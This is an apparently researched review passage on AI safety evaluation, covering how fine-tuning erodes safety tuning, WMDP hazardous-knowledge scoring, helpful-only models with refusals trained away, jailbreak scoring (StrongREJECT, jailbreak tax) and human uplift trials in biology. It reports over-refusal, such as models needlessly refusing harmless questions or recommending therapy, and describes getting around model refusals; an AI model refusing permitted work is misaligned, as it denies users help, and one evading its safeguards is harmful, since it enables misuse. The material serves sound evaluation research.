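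The figures support the practical advice better than the theory. Models trained on explanations ended with the lowest harmful rate partly because they started with the lowest. On Qwen2.5, the rate rose by 30 percentage points after training on explanations and by only 26 after training on stock refusals. On both Qwen2.5 and Mistral, it rose least after training on the chat model's responses. The Llama 3 results fit the theory better. In a further test that replaced Alpaca with about 7,500 school mathematics problems, Llama 3's refusal rate fell from 61% to 16% after training on stock refusals and from 68% to 34% after training on explanations. Across all the models, the loss of safety was only weakly correlated (0.28) with how improbable the safety responses were under the base model.

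After the harmless training, every version in the table gave harmful responses to at least 59% of the requests. DPO did not prevent the loss of safety either. It lowered an instruction-tuned Mistral model's rate of harmful responses to 0.06%, but the same Alpaca training then raised it to 75%. These models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and fairly light safety tuning, so a large commercial model might lose less of its safety.

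### Needless refusals

Adding more safety examples to fix this can make a model too cautious. Bianchi and colleagues tested their models on 50 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as questions about killing weeds. LLaMA 7B, when trained with 2,000 safety examples, responded with needless caution to more than half of them.

Bai and colleagues had encountered the same problem a year earlier. Some of their assistants recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The researchers traced this to their data collection, in which crowdworkers picked the more harmful response at each step. The resulting data showed what to avoid but rarely included good responses to difficult requests. Flat refusals scored well and were easy to learn. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

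*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) describes the opposite of a helpful-only model, one trained only for harmlessness. This model appeared to be the most harmless of three and became steadily less helpful. Its harm score may make it look more harmless than it is, because the scale can reward evasive answers.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the proportion of safety examples from 10% to 80%. Higher proportions made Mistral and Qwen2.5 safer and helped them stay safe after later training, but made them less useful. At the top of the range, further increases did not make the models any safer immediately after tuning.

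The proportion of safety examples can't be the only cause of needless refusals. They made up 9% of the data for Bianchi's most cautious model and 10% for Zhang's Llama 3 models, yet Zhang's models needlessly refused only 8% to 10% of a larger set of similar questions. Llama 3 is a more capable base model, and the two studies judged refusals differently. The harmless examples may also matter. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data had too few harmless requests that look harmful. Zhang and colleagues took the harmful and harmless instructions for Llama 3 from the same dataset, so the model probably had to learn to tell similar requests apart.

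## Hazardous-knowledge scores before and after safety tuning

Refusal rates measure how often a model declines to answer, but not what it would have answered. To test whether safety tuning removes hazardous knowledge, researchers need a method that works on both base models, which often drift off topic, and safety-tuned models, which refuse. WMDP has become the usual choice, partly because it can be scored without having the model generate text.

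### What WMDP asks

A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote the WMDP questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), the writers first worked out how a language model might help someone prepare an attack, then wrote questions that such a person might face along the way. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. An early version had 4,157 questions, and the published version has 3,668. *Exploration Hacking* (2026), which still uses the test, lists 1,273 questions on biology, 408 on chemistry and 1,987 on cybersecurity. Because more than half the questions concern cybersecurity, a combined score depends mostly on that subject, and researchers usually report the three subjects separately.

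A public list of dangerous facts would help attackers, so the questions instead test a precursor, a neighbour or a component of those facts. For example, if the hazardous knowledge were how to soft-boil an egg, a question about how heat changes egg white would test a precursor, one about poaching eggs would test a neighbour, and one about when to take the pan off the heat would test a component. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive, and two more specialists checked every question on biology and chemistry.

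Li and colleagues checked whether WMDP is a good proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology by using 122 questions that the screening had removed as too sensitive to publish. Two chat models, with 7 and 34 billion parameters, scored about as well on these private questions as on the public ones, both before and after training designed to remove hazardous knowledge. This supports using WMDP as a proxy, though the check covered one subject and used only multiple-choice questions.

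Low WMDP scores are more informative than high ones. A model that scores poorly probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that a model can write a working procedure.

### Reading an answer from a model that refuses

The tester gives the model a question with its four options and looks at the probabilities for the next token. Whichever of A, B, C and D has the highest probability counts as the answer:

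$$\hat{a} = \underset{a \in \{A, B, C, D\}}{\arg\max}\; p(a \mid \text{question and options}).$$

All other tokens are ignored, however likely they are. In this imaginary example, the correct answer is B.

| Next token | Safety-tuned model | Base model |
|---|---|---|
| "I", opening a refusal | 90% | 1% |
| A line break | 1% | 60% |
| A | 1% | 6% |
| **B** | **6%** | **20%** |
| C | 1% | 8% |
| D | 1% | 5% |

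This method, called likelihood scoring, records B as the answer for both models. If the models wrote freely, the safety-tuned model would almost certainly refuse and the base model would probably start a new line.

Safety-tuned models rarely need this method. Bowen and colleagues found that refusals of WMDP's chemistry questions were extremely rare, because the questions are worded harmlessly. For base models, the method largely avoids the off-task text that complicates compliance tests.

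Multiple-choice scores can understate what a model knows, because some information may not show up in the answer probabilities and a base model may have had little practice with lettered options. *Deep Ignorance* tested the effect of practice by training a base model with 6.9 billion parameters on almost 100,000 general multiple-choice documents. Its accuracy on a difficult subset of WMDP's biology questions rose only from 43.55% to 45.62%. That model had already seen a good deal of instruction data in pretraining, so a base model that had seen less might gain more.

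Random guessing earns 25%, which makes a weak model look better informed than it is. Suppose a model has the answer to a share $K$ of the questions and guesses at random on the rest. Its accuracy is then $a = K + 0.25(1 - K)$, and solving for $K$ gives the chance-corrected score:

$$K = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

The correction for random guessing converts an accuracy of 25% to 0 and 62.5% to 0.5. It assumes that a model that doesn't know the answer can do no better than guess at random, which is untrue for many WMDP questions.

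Small differences in score may also be sampling noise, because each subject has a limited number of questions. At an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points for chemistry and 1.4 for biology.

### Base models and their tuned versions

Relatively few publications report scores for both a base model and its tuned version, measured in the same way. *Deep Ignorance* includes two such pairs in a table that compares its own models with other open-weight models. The last two columns show scores after the chance correction.

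| WMDP biology | Base | Tuned | Base, corrected | Tuned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.32% | 66.38% | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.04% | 63.86% | 0.48 | 0.52 |

After tuning, OLMo answered 12 fewer of the 1,273 questions correctly, and Gemma answered 36 more. If tuning had removed the knowledge, both scores would have dropped towards 25%.

Tulu 3 8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which share a base model, scored 69.60% and 72.43%. This gap of almost three points is about as large as the difference between Gemma's base and tuned versions. Changes of this size seem to be an ordinary side effect of tuning.

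The pairs can't rule out a small or selective loss of hazardous knowledge. Safety tuning might remove a few especially dangerous facts that WMDP deliberately omits, although the check against the 122 private questions gives some reason to expect a model's scores on the public and private questions to move together. Both models are also small, and the table covers only biology. For chemistry and cybersecurity, the closest comparison is between a safety-tuned model and a helpful-only model made from it.

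### Safety-tuned and helpful-only models

In March 2025, Bowen and colleagues reported this comparison for five Llama 3 chat models. They trained each one further until it rarely refused, then measured its accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions and its refusal rate on the harmful requests in AdvBench.

| Llama model | Chemistry accuracy, chat | Chemistry accuracy, helpful-only | AdvBench refusals, chat | AdvBench refusals, helpful-only |
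|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 3.2 3B | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| 3.1 8B | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 3.3 70B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.05 |

The 8B model went from refusing almost every harmful request to refusing none, while its chemistry accuracy fell by two points, which is within the standard error. The 70B models' accuracy did not change.

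These results show that refusals and knowledge can vary separately. Before the extra training, the 8B chat model answered 54% of the chemistry questions correctly while refusing 99% of AdvBench's requests, so refusal training had not erased its chemistry knowledge. Refusal training also had not hidden part of that knowledge from the multiple-choice test, because accuracy did not rise when the refusals stopped. The extra training was far too brief to have taught the model the subject again.

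*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen et al., 2025) extended the comparison to all three WMDP subjects and to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and tested several ways of producing helpful-only models. With the method used for the paper's opening chart, no Llama or Qwen2.5 model's accuracy changed by more than two points in any subject, except that the smallest Qwen2.5 model lost up to six points. Some versions made with other methods lost more, including a large Qwen2.5 model whose cybersecurity accuracy fell from 63% to 54%. Further training can therefore damage knowledge, but the models did not gain substantial knowledge when they stopped refusing.

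None of these comparisons is between a chat model and its base. Both models in each pair have been through safety tuning, so any knowledge it erased would be missing from both. If a base model scored 0.64 in chemistry and lost ten points in safety tuning, its chat version would score 0.54, and a helpful-only version made from that chat model would score about the same, so comparing the two would not reveal the loss. The OLMo and Gemma pairs make a loss on this scale unlikely, at least in biology. Together, the two kinds of comparison suggest that safety tuning gates hazardous knowledge rather than removing it, although no model in these studies has scores for all three of its base, safety-tuned and helpful-only versions.

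Outsiders usually can't obtain a helpful-only version of a closed commercial model, so Bowen and colleagues treated a chat model's multiple-choice accuracy as a minimum estimate of its knowledge. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o scored 70% to 75% on WMDP chemistry, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. GPT-4o complied with about half of a set of dangerous chemistry requests, and the other three with 10% to 15%. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the comparison still shows why testers should report both accuracy and compliance, since o1 and GPT-4o had about the same accuracy but GPT-4o complied several times as often.

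The policy conclusions depended heavily on the accuracy threshold. If 60% accuracy was unacceptably high, GPT-4o needed better refusals before any release, while o1 could be offered as a restricted service. If anything up to 80% was acceptable, all four models might be deployed. Bowen and colleagues chose both thresholds only as illustrations.

### Multiplying knowledge by compliance

A direct test of dangerous ability would put realistic requests to a model and check its answers against those of experts. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no such public test and warned that publishing one could be a security risk. They instead estimate a model's "effective dangerous capabilities" by multiplying two numbers:

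$$E = \text{WMDP accuracy} \times \text{compliance rate}.$$

The safety gap is $E$ for a helpful-only model minus $E$ for the released chat model. $E$ is 0 for a model that has a lot of knowledge but always refuses, and also for a model that complies but gets everything wrong.

Bowen and colleagues' chemistry results are a worked example. Besides AdvBench, they used 39 open-ended requests that GPT-4o had rewritten from WMDP questions and a safety classifier had flagged as unsafe. The 8B chat model refused 80% of these requests, and its helpful-only version refused 8%. If every other response counts as compliance, the compliance rates are 0.20 and 0.92. The last column uses the chance-corrected score instead of accuracy, with scores below chance set to 0.

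| Model | Accuracy | Compliance | Product | Corrected product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B chat | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| 8B helpful-only | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1B chat | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 1B helpful-only | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0 |

For the 8B model, the product more than quadruples even though accuracy falls slightly. All of the increase comes from compliance.

The 1B model's score shows a flaw in the formula. The helpful-only version scores 0.21, almost half the 8B model's score, even though the 1B model's accuracy is no better than random guessing. Guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, but a model answering an open-ended question has no options to guess from. The chance correction removes the credit for guessing.

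*The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports a chemistry accuracy of 0.40 for the same 1B chat model, compared with Bowen's 0.22, so it is unclear how little chemistry the model knows. Their scores also differ by 18 percentage points for the 3B model but are nearly equal for the 8B model (0.53 and 0.54). Differences in prompts or scoring software may affect small models more. The example therefore shows how the formula treats chance-level accuracy, but it doesn't prove that the 1B model knows no chemistry.

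Multiplying the two rates is also valid only if knowledge and compliance are independent. Suppose a model could correctly answer 50 of 100 dangerous requests and attempts 50. The product predicts 25 correct answers, but the true number could be anywhere from 0 (if the model refuses every request it could answer correctly) to 50 (if it attempts exactly those requests). Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy figure comes from harmless questions. If models are less accurate on dangerous ones, the product is too high.

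Bowen's data give some reason to worry about this. The researchers also scored the answers to the 39 open-ended requests for accuracy. The 8B chat model got 18% right and its helpful-only version 15%, a difference of one answer, although the product would suggest a large increase. They were right to have little confidence in these scores, since the sample is tiny and the automated judge sometimes credited a model with more correct answers than its refusal rate allowed. Still, the paper's only direct check doesn't show that increase, and separate evidence is needed on whether this kind of knowledge yields usable help.

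### How the gap grows with model size

For their own estimates, Dombrowski and colleagues used a language model to help write a larger set of requests, including 283 about biological weapons. The table shows the Llama 3 results for biology. Each cell gives the number for the chat model first, then the number for a helpful-only version.

| Parameters | WMDP accuracy | Compliance | Product | Safety gap |
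|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.57 → 0.57 | 0.02 → 0.58 | 0.01 → 0.33 | 0.32 |
| 3 billion | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.70 | 0.02 → 0.47 | 0.45 |
| 8 billion | 0.73 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.73 | 0.00 → 0.53 | 0.53 |
| 70 billion (Llama 3.3) | 0.82 → 0.82 | 0.18 → 0.78 | 0.15 → 0.64 | 0.49 |
| 405 billion | 0.85 → 0.85 | 0.03 → 0.80 | 0.03 → 0.68 | 0.65 |

The gap roughly doubles between the smallest model and the largest, which supports the paper's conclusion that testing only chat models hides a risk that grows with size. Four of the five chat models look almost equally safe, with products of 0.03 or less, although their knowledge differs widely. The increase isn't perfectly steady, because the 70-billion-parameter chat model already complied more often than the other chat models.

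Greater knowledge accounts for a little more than half of the rise in the helpful-only product, from 0.33 to 0.68. The rest comes from compliance, which rose from 0.58 to 0.80. That increase may depend more on how completely the extra training removed refusals at each size than on any danger in the model itself. With chance-corrected accuracy, the gap grows somewhat faster, from 0.24 to 0.62.

For Qwen2.5, by contrast, much of the gap's growth from −0.15 to 0.60 occurred because larger chat models refused more. The smallest, with half a billion parameters, complied with 74% of the biology requests, while the largest, with 72 billion, complied with 21%. The gap was negative at the smallest size because the extra training made that model less compliant. A wide gap can therefore be a sign of good safety tuning, so the helpful-only product is more useful than the gap for deciding whether to publish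 a model's weights.

The product also does not measure damage to the model's writing. In most of the helpful-only versions, the quality of answers to harmless trivia questions fell by 10 to 30 points, while WMDP accuracy barely changed. The quality loss was smaller in larger models, and one of the methods caused almost none.

### Guessable and harmless questions

Many WMDP questions can be answered without knowing the subject. *Deep Ignorance* reports that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right, which would be a score of 0.28 after the chance correction.

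In a further test, three open-weight models received only the answer options, without the questions. They chose correctly between 50% and 55% of the time, and all three were right on 405 of the 1,273 questions. If they had guessed independently at random, all three would have been right on only about 20. At least one of the models, Llama 3.3 70B, is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because its training data reportedly end in December 2023, three months before WMDP appeared.

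The researchers therefore built two stricter subsets. Robust drops those 405 questions and keeps 868. Verified Cloze keeps 1,076 questions that make sense without a list of options. For Verified Cloze, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other three, adjusts for length, and takes the most probable answer. Random guessing would still score 25%, since each question has four possible answers.

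| Model | All questions | Robust | Verified Cloze |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B, base | 67.32% | 58.29% | 42.94% |
| OLMo 2 7B, tuned | 66.38% | 56.45% | 45.35% |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 61.04% | 52.42% | 36.15% |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned | 63.86% | 53.69% | 38.10% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.60% | 61.41% | 49.81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.43% | 64.63% | 46.28% |

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's score falls from 72.43% on the full set to 64.63% and then 46.28%. Corrected for chance, these scores are 0.63, 0.53 and 0.28, so the model's apparent knowledge depends greatly on the format.

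The lowest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. An expert can sometimes spot the one correct statement among four without seeing the question, so the Robust subset probably excludes some questions that do test knowledge. The Cloze format can lower a model's score merely because the correct answer is oddly worded. Tulu 3 scores lower than Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the full set but higher in the Cloze format.

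The comparison between base and tuned models is more reliable than the absolute scores. On Robust, OLMo scores nearly two points lower after tuning and Gemma just over one point higher. On Verified Cloze, both score about two points higher. Scores don't fall consistently in any format. However, 25 of Gemma's 36 additional correct answers on the full set were on the guessable questions, so that improvement looks less like extra knowledge. Tuning may have made Gemma better at taking multiple-choice tests.

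Some questions also test nothing dangerous. For *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters examined 128 of the cybersecurity questions and judged 20 of them, or 16%, to be harmless. A model could lose all its dangerous knowledge and still answer these correctly. If it guessed on the other 108 and got all 20 harmless ones right, it would score

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 20}{128} \approx 0.37.$$

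A model may therefore score well above 25% even after its hazardous knowledge has been completely removed. This conclusion makes the paper's own removal method look better, since that method left a model at exactly 37%. The harmless questions matter less when comparing base and tuned models, because both scores stay far above that level.

### Newer tests

WMDP's biology questions are now too easy to separate the strongest models well. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, already answered 85% of them correctly. The questions have also been public since March 2024, so newer models may have trained on them.

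*Deep Ignorance* cites the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025) as a harder multiple-choice test. It uses images as well as text, so it is better suited to recent commercial models than to the text-only base models in most comparisons.

*Deep Ignorance* also introduces its own test of 1,000 questions, which Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Claude was instructed to write questions that experts could answer from memory and that other people would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. It was also told to keep the answers similar in length, so that a model couldn't score well by picking the longest one. In the open-book version, the model receives the abstract with the question, so it can do well without having stored the answer. The closed-book version is better for testing whether safety tuning removes knowledge, because the model has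 to answer from its weights alone.

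## How usable the harmful answers are

Neither a WMDP score nor a compliance rate measures whether anyone could act on what a model writes. When Bowen and colleagues removed an 8-billion-parameter chat model's refusals, the model attempted far more of their chemistry requests but, in a small check, got no more of them right. Usability therefore has to be tested separately, and there is little evidence on it because grading dangerous answers takes specialists and publishing the answers could help an attacker.

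### What makes an answer usable

A response that doesn't refuse can still contain nothing useful. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that expresses delight at the request and then only repeats the request's words. Two older scoring methods rated this response a complete success for the attacker.

A usable answer must be correct, specific and complete, and the user must be able to spot any mistakes that remain. If someone asks how to soft-boil an egg, "forty minutes" is specific but wrong, and "boil it until it is ready" is correct but too vague to follow. "Six minutes" is correct and specific, but incomplete for a reader who doesn't know whether to start timing in cold or boiling water. An experienced cook would notice that forty minutes is wrong and could fill in the missing detail, while someone who knew nothing about eggs could do neither.

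Small mistakes add up over a long procedure. Suppose an imaginary procedure has ten steps, all of which must be right, and mistakes occur independently. If the model gets each step right with probability $p$, and the user catches and corrects a share $c$ of its mistakes, the chance that the whole procedure is right is

$$\left[p + c(1-p)\right]^{10}.$$

| Chance that the model gets a step right | User catches no mistakes | User catches half | User catches nine in ten |
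|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 35% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 95% | 99% |

An expert using the weakest of these models does far better than a novice using the middle one, though the expert also needs the model less. Unlike in the example, people doing real work can try again after a failure. The example still shows why a model that answers four out of five WMDP questions correctly may be a poor guide to a long procedure.

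### How StrongREJECT scores an answer

Many papers on jailbreaks claim success rates close to 100%. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce one attack with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. Its developers had shown the opening of an answer that looked like real instructions, but the full answers in the reproduction were mostly empty or incoherent.

They traced such claims partly to the requests. In AdvBench, for example, 24 of the 520 requests ask for instructions for making a bomb. Other sets contain questions that no one could answer from the information given, or that chat models answer without a jailbreak. StrongREJECT replaces these with 313 distinct requests in six categories, such as disinformation and non-violent crime. Leading chat models refused all of them, and each has an answer that a grader can check.

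StrongREJECT also changes the scoring. A language model reads the request and the response, and decides whether the response is a refusal. It then rates how specific and how convincing the response is, each from 1 to 5, and the software converts these ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The score is

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2},$$

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0 however well written it is. So does a response that complies but gets the lowest rating on both scales. A response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for how convincing it is scores $(0.75 + 0.25)/2 = 0.5$.

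To compare scoring methods, the researchers had five paid raters judge 1,361 responses from four chat models, including one whose developers had trained away its refusals, and took the median rating as the correct score. In the table, bias is the average amount by which a method's score exceeded the median human rating, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Scoring method | Form of the score | Bias | Average error |
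|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | Yes or no | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| Language model asked whether the response refuses | Yes or no | +0.35 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 asked how harmful the response is | Graded | +0.21 | 0.26 |
| HarmBench classifier | Yes or no | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT | Graded | +0.01 | 0.08 |

Using a phrase search to count every response without a refusal as a success overstated harm by almost half the scale. The rank correlation between the phrase search and the human raters across jailbreaks was −0.39, so the jailbreaks that looked most effective tended to produce the least useful answers. StrongREJECT's correlation with the human raters was 0.85.

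Earlier claims were inflated mainly because the scorers checked for refusals instead of useful content. Souly and colleagues also criticise yes-or-no scores for hiding differences in quality, but the HarmBench classifier gives yes-or-no scores and had almost no bias.

StrongREJECT is better at recognising worthless answers than at grading useful ones. The published error figures imply that the raters gave at least 74% of the responses the lowest possible score. On the rest, StrongREJECT's average error was 0.20. It also rates whether an answer is convincing, which is easier to judge than whether it is correct, so a fluent false answer could score well. The researchers reduced this problem by choosing requests that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. That choice also makes the test safe to publish. However, a high score shows that a model gives help that is already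 easy to find, and is little evidence that it can provide rare expertise.

### Accuracy lost when a model's refusals fail

Souly and colleagues noticed that jailbreaks tend to make a model less capable. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured this loss without having to grade dangerous answers. They took questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems and WMDP's biology questions, and made Llama 3.1 models refuse them. They then got around the refusals and checked whether the answers were right. If $A_0$ is a model's accuracy before it learned to refuse and $A_1$ its accuracy on the questions it answers afterwards, the jailbreak tax is

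$$T = \frac{A_0 - A_1}{A_0}.$$

Refusals don't count in $A_1$, so the tax measures only the quality of the answers an attacker gets. The loss ranged from almost nothing to 92% in mathematics. The 70-billion-parameter model normally solved 93.9% of the school problems, so a loss of 92% would leave it solving fewer than one in ten. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refused because of its own safety training, the largest loss was 26%. Success at getting an answer did not predict whether the answer was right, and neither larger models nor easier problems reliably reduced the loss.

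In the cases with almost no loss, the Llama models could still solve the problems they had learned to refuse, so refusal training had blocked the ability without removing it. But the researchers had added these refusals with a standing instruction or a short round of training, so the result is weaker evidence about the more extensive safety tuning of commercial models.

A newer study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that stronger models lose much less capability when jailbroken. The average loss was 33.1% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. Losses were larger on reasoning than on recall. These figures are for multiple-choice questions, and for each test the researchers kept the best result from ten ways of asking. An attacker who can't grade the answers would find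 it harder to pick the best one. In a preliminary experiment on a longer task that the model had to carry out itself, the average loss was 40%.

The two studies disagree about whether capability helps, but they cover different models and attacks. Zhu and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, argue that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. Their results support that advice for factual questions, but less strongly for long tasks, where one early mistake can ruin everything that follows.

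### Base models and retrained chat models

A base model usually has weaker refusals to get around, so an attacker who starts from one might lose less accuracy. In the most direct comparison of answer quality, *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reported that answers from the base model Llama 2 7B averaged 3.05 out of 5 when prompted with only the question and 4.30 when prepared examples were added. A chat model retrained on harmful data averaged 3.93.

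The scale makes these averages hard to trust. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the final score is the unweighted average of the five ratings. One of the qualities, relevance, is how closely the answer follows the harmful request. The table compares two sets of answers from the 70-billion-parameter base model. For one set, the prompt was designed to make the model behave like a helpful and safe assistant, and the relevance score suggests that the model mostly declined.

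| Quality | Bare question | Mostly declined |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 3.55 | 1.22 |
| Clarity | 4.01 | 4.99 |
| Factual accuracy | 3.86 | 4.99 |
| Depth | 2.21 | 3.77 |
| Detail | 2.02 | 1.49 |
| Average | 3.13 | 3.29 |

Averaging the five qualities rates the mostly declined answers as more dangerous than the answers to the bare questions. A refusal is clear and contains no false statements, so it scores nearly full marks on two qualities that don't matter if the model hasn't helped. StrongREJECT avoids this mistake by multiplying scores. Putting all five qualities on a scale from 0 to 1 and multiplying relevance by the average of the other four gives the bare questions 0.32 and the mostly declined set 0.04. The three Llama 2 7B results keep their order under this correction, so the flaw alone doesn't overturn the main finding.

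Other problems affect that finding more. The chat model in the comparison had been trained further on harmful data, which can damage a model's writing, as Dombrowski and colleagues found for most of their helpful-only models. The comparison didn't include an ordinary chat model with its refusals circumvented, so it can't show whether such a model would help an attacker more. No specialist in weapons, fraud or malware judged the answers. GPT-4 rated them, and people approved 87.5% of its explanations, but an explanation can seem reasonable to someone who can't tell whether the advice would work. All the models date from 2023, when base and chat models were both much weaker.

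Base models are arguably the greater danger because they have had no safety tuning. An attacker doesn't need to disguise a request or distract the model from a refusal, and so avoids the loss of accuracy that Nikolić and colleagues measured with these methods. This advantage is shrinking for some models. Qwen3.5's base version, for example, refused nearly every harmful request in the test by Peng and colleagues. An attacker also has to keep a base model on the subject.

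Chat models are better suited than base models to work that takes many steps. Instruction tuning teaches them to follow a plan, respond when a user reports a problem, and correct an earlier answer. A base model can continue a conversation about a failed experiment, but it is trained to produce plausible text, so it may write a message from someone else who doesn't know what went wrong instead of solving the problem.

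Which type of model gives the most usable harmful answers probably depends on the task. For a single persuasive text, a base model can be enough, as studies of GPT-3's propaganda found. For a long technical procedure, a helpful-only model is likely to be more useful than a base model or a jailbroken chat model, because it follows instructions and has no refusals to get around. To test this properly, specialists would have to grade answers from all three to the same dangerous tasks, without knowing which model wrote each answer.

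### Early studies with human users

Automated scores can't show what a person could do with the answers. Uplift studies come closer, because they measure how much better people do with a model than without it. All the published ones use models that follow instructions, so they provide no direct evidence about base models.

In *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) gave 17 people one to three hours to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. Participants ranged from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and they posed openly as terrorists. They could search the web and question two versions of Llama 2 70B. One was Meta's safety-tuned chat model, though the paper calls it "Base", and it refused almost every openly malicious request. Other developers had retrained the second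 to answer without regard for safety. The researchers had also trained it on virology papers, but this extra training did not noticeably improve it.

Nobody obtained all the information needed, although one participant came very close. The modified model invented citations and scientific facts, and participants wasted much of their time following these up. When the researchers questioned the model themselves, it could supply all the key information, provided that the user recognised and ignored its wrong answers. Most of the people the researchers were worried about are novices, who would not know enough to spot the errors.

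The study also had no group that used only the internet. Gopal and colleagues drew their checklist of key information from public sources, so participants might have found some of it without a model. All but one participant reported that the modified model was much more helpful than the chat model, but the chat model refused to answer, so this does not show whether the modified model was more helpful than a search engine.

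Later studies added the missing control group, with mixed results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists several in a review of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In 2024, a comparison of 15 small teams found no significant difference between teams that had a language model as well as the web and teams that had only the web ($p = 0.64$). An Anthropic trial that year also found no significant uplift. It involved 30 experts, and the models included a helpful-only version of Claude 3. In 2025, Anthropic reported that people did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4, but gave only descriptive statistics. The change may reflect better models, but it's hard to be sure because the samples were small and the tasks differed.

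### Biology problems on a screen

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found substantial uplift. It gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several leading models from 2025, and the others could use only the internet. The paper describes the group with models as 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This seems to be an odds ratio, because accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, a difference of roughly 3.5 times.

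On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting in laboratory work, novices scored 5.1% with the internet and 27.7% with models. Experts without models scored 22.2%. The models often scored higher alone than novices did using them. On a molecular biology test, for example, the models scored 49.2% and novices using them scored 25.3%. Most participants tried to verify the models' answers, so some probably rejected correct answers or chose the wrong one when models gave different answers. Participants with models were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely certain.

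On one task, the models gave no uplift. Both groups received the scientific paper that described the method they needed, and the group without models scored slightly higher (58.2% against 53.4%). The researchers suspect the models didn't help because their main contribution would have been finding that information. They also acknowledge that they left out part of the instructions and that some models refused, so the result is uncertain. It still suggests why a control group matters, since a model's apparent usefulness depends on what else the user has.

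Nearly 90% of the participants with models showed no sign of trouble with safeguards. Zhang and colleagues suggest that plausible but wrong answers may hinder an attacker more than refusals, which a user recognises at once. Their results on overconfidence make this believable, but a model that gave such answers would also mislead biologists with legitimate questions.

### A trial in a real laboratory

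The best evidence on practical work comes from a randomised trial, and its results are much less encouraging for a would-be attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) followed 153 people with little or no laboratory experience for eight weeks, from June to August 2025. They worked alone, without instruction, on tasks that model the steps for producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. Half could use only the internet, while the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the separate classifiers that normally block dangerous exchanges.

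Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with anything from models cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to models multiplying it by 2.6.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, so its failure to find a significant effect is weak evidence that there was none.

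Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

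The models helped least with assembling DNA, where they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models ordered their materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to order the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's senior authors, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often gave answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells and equipment.

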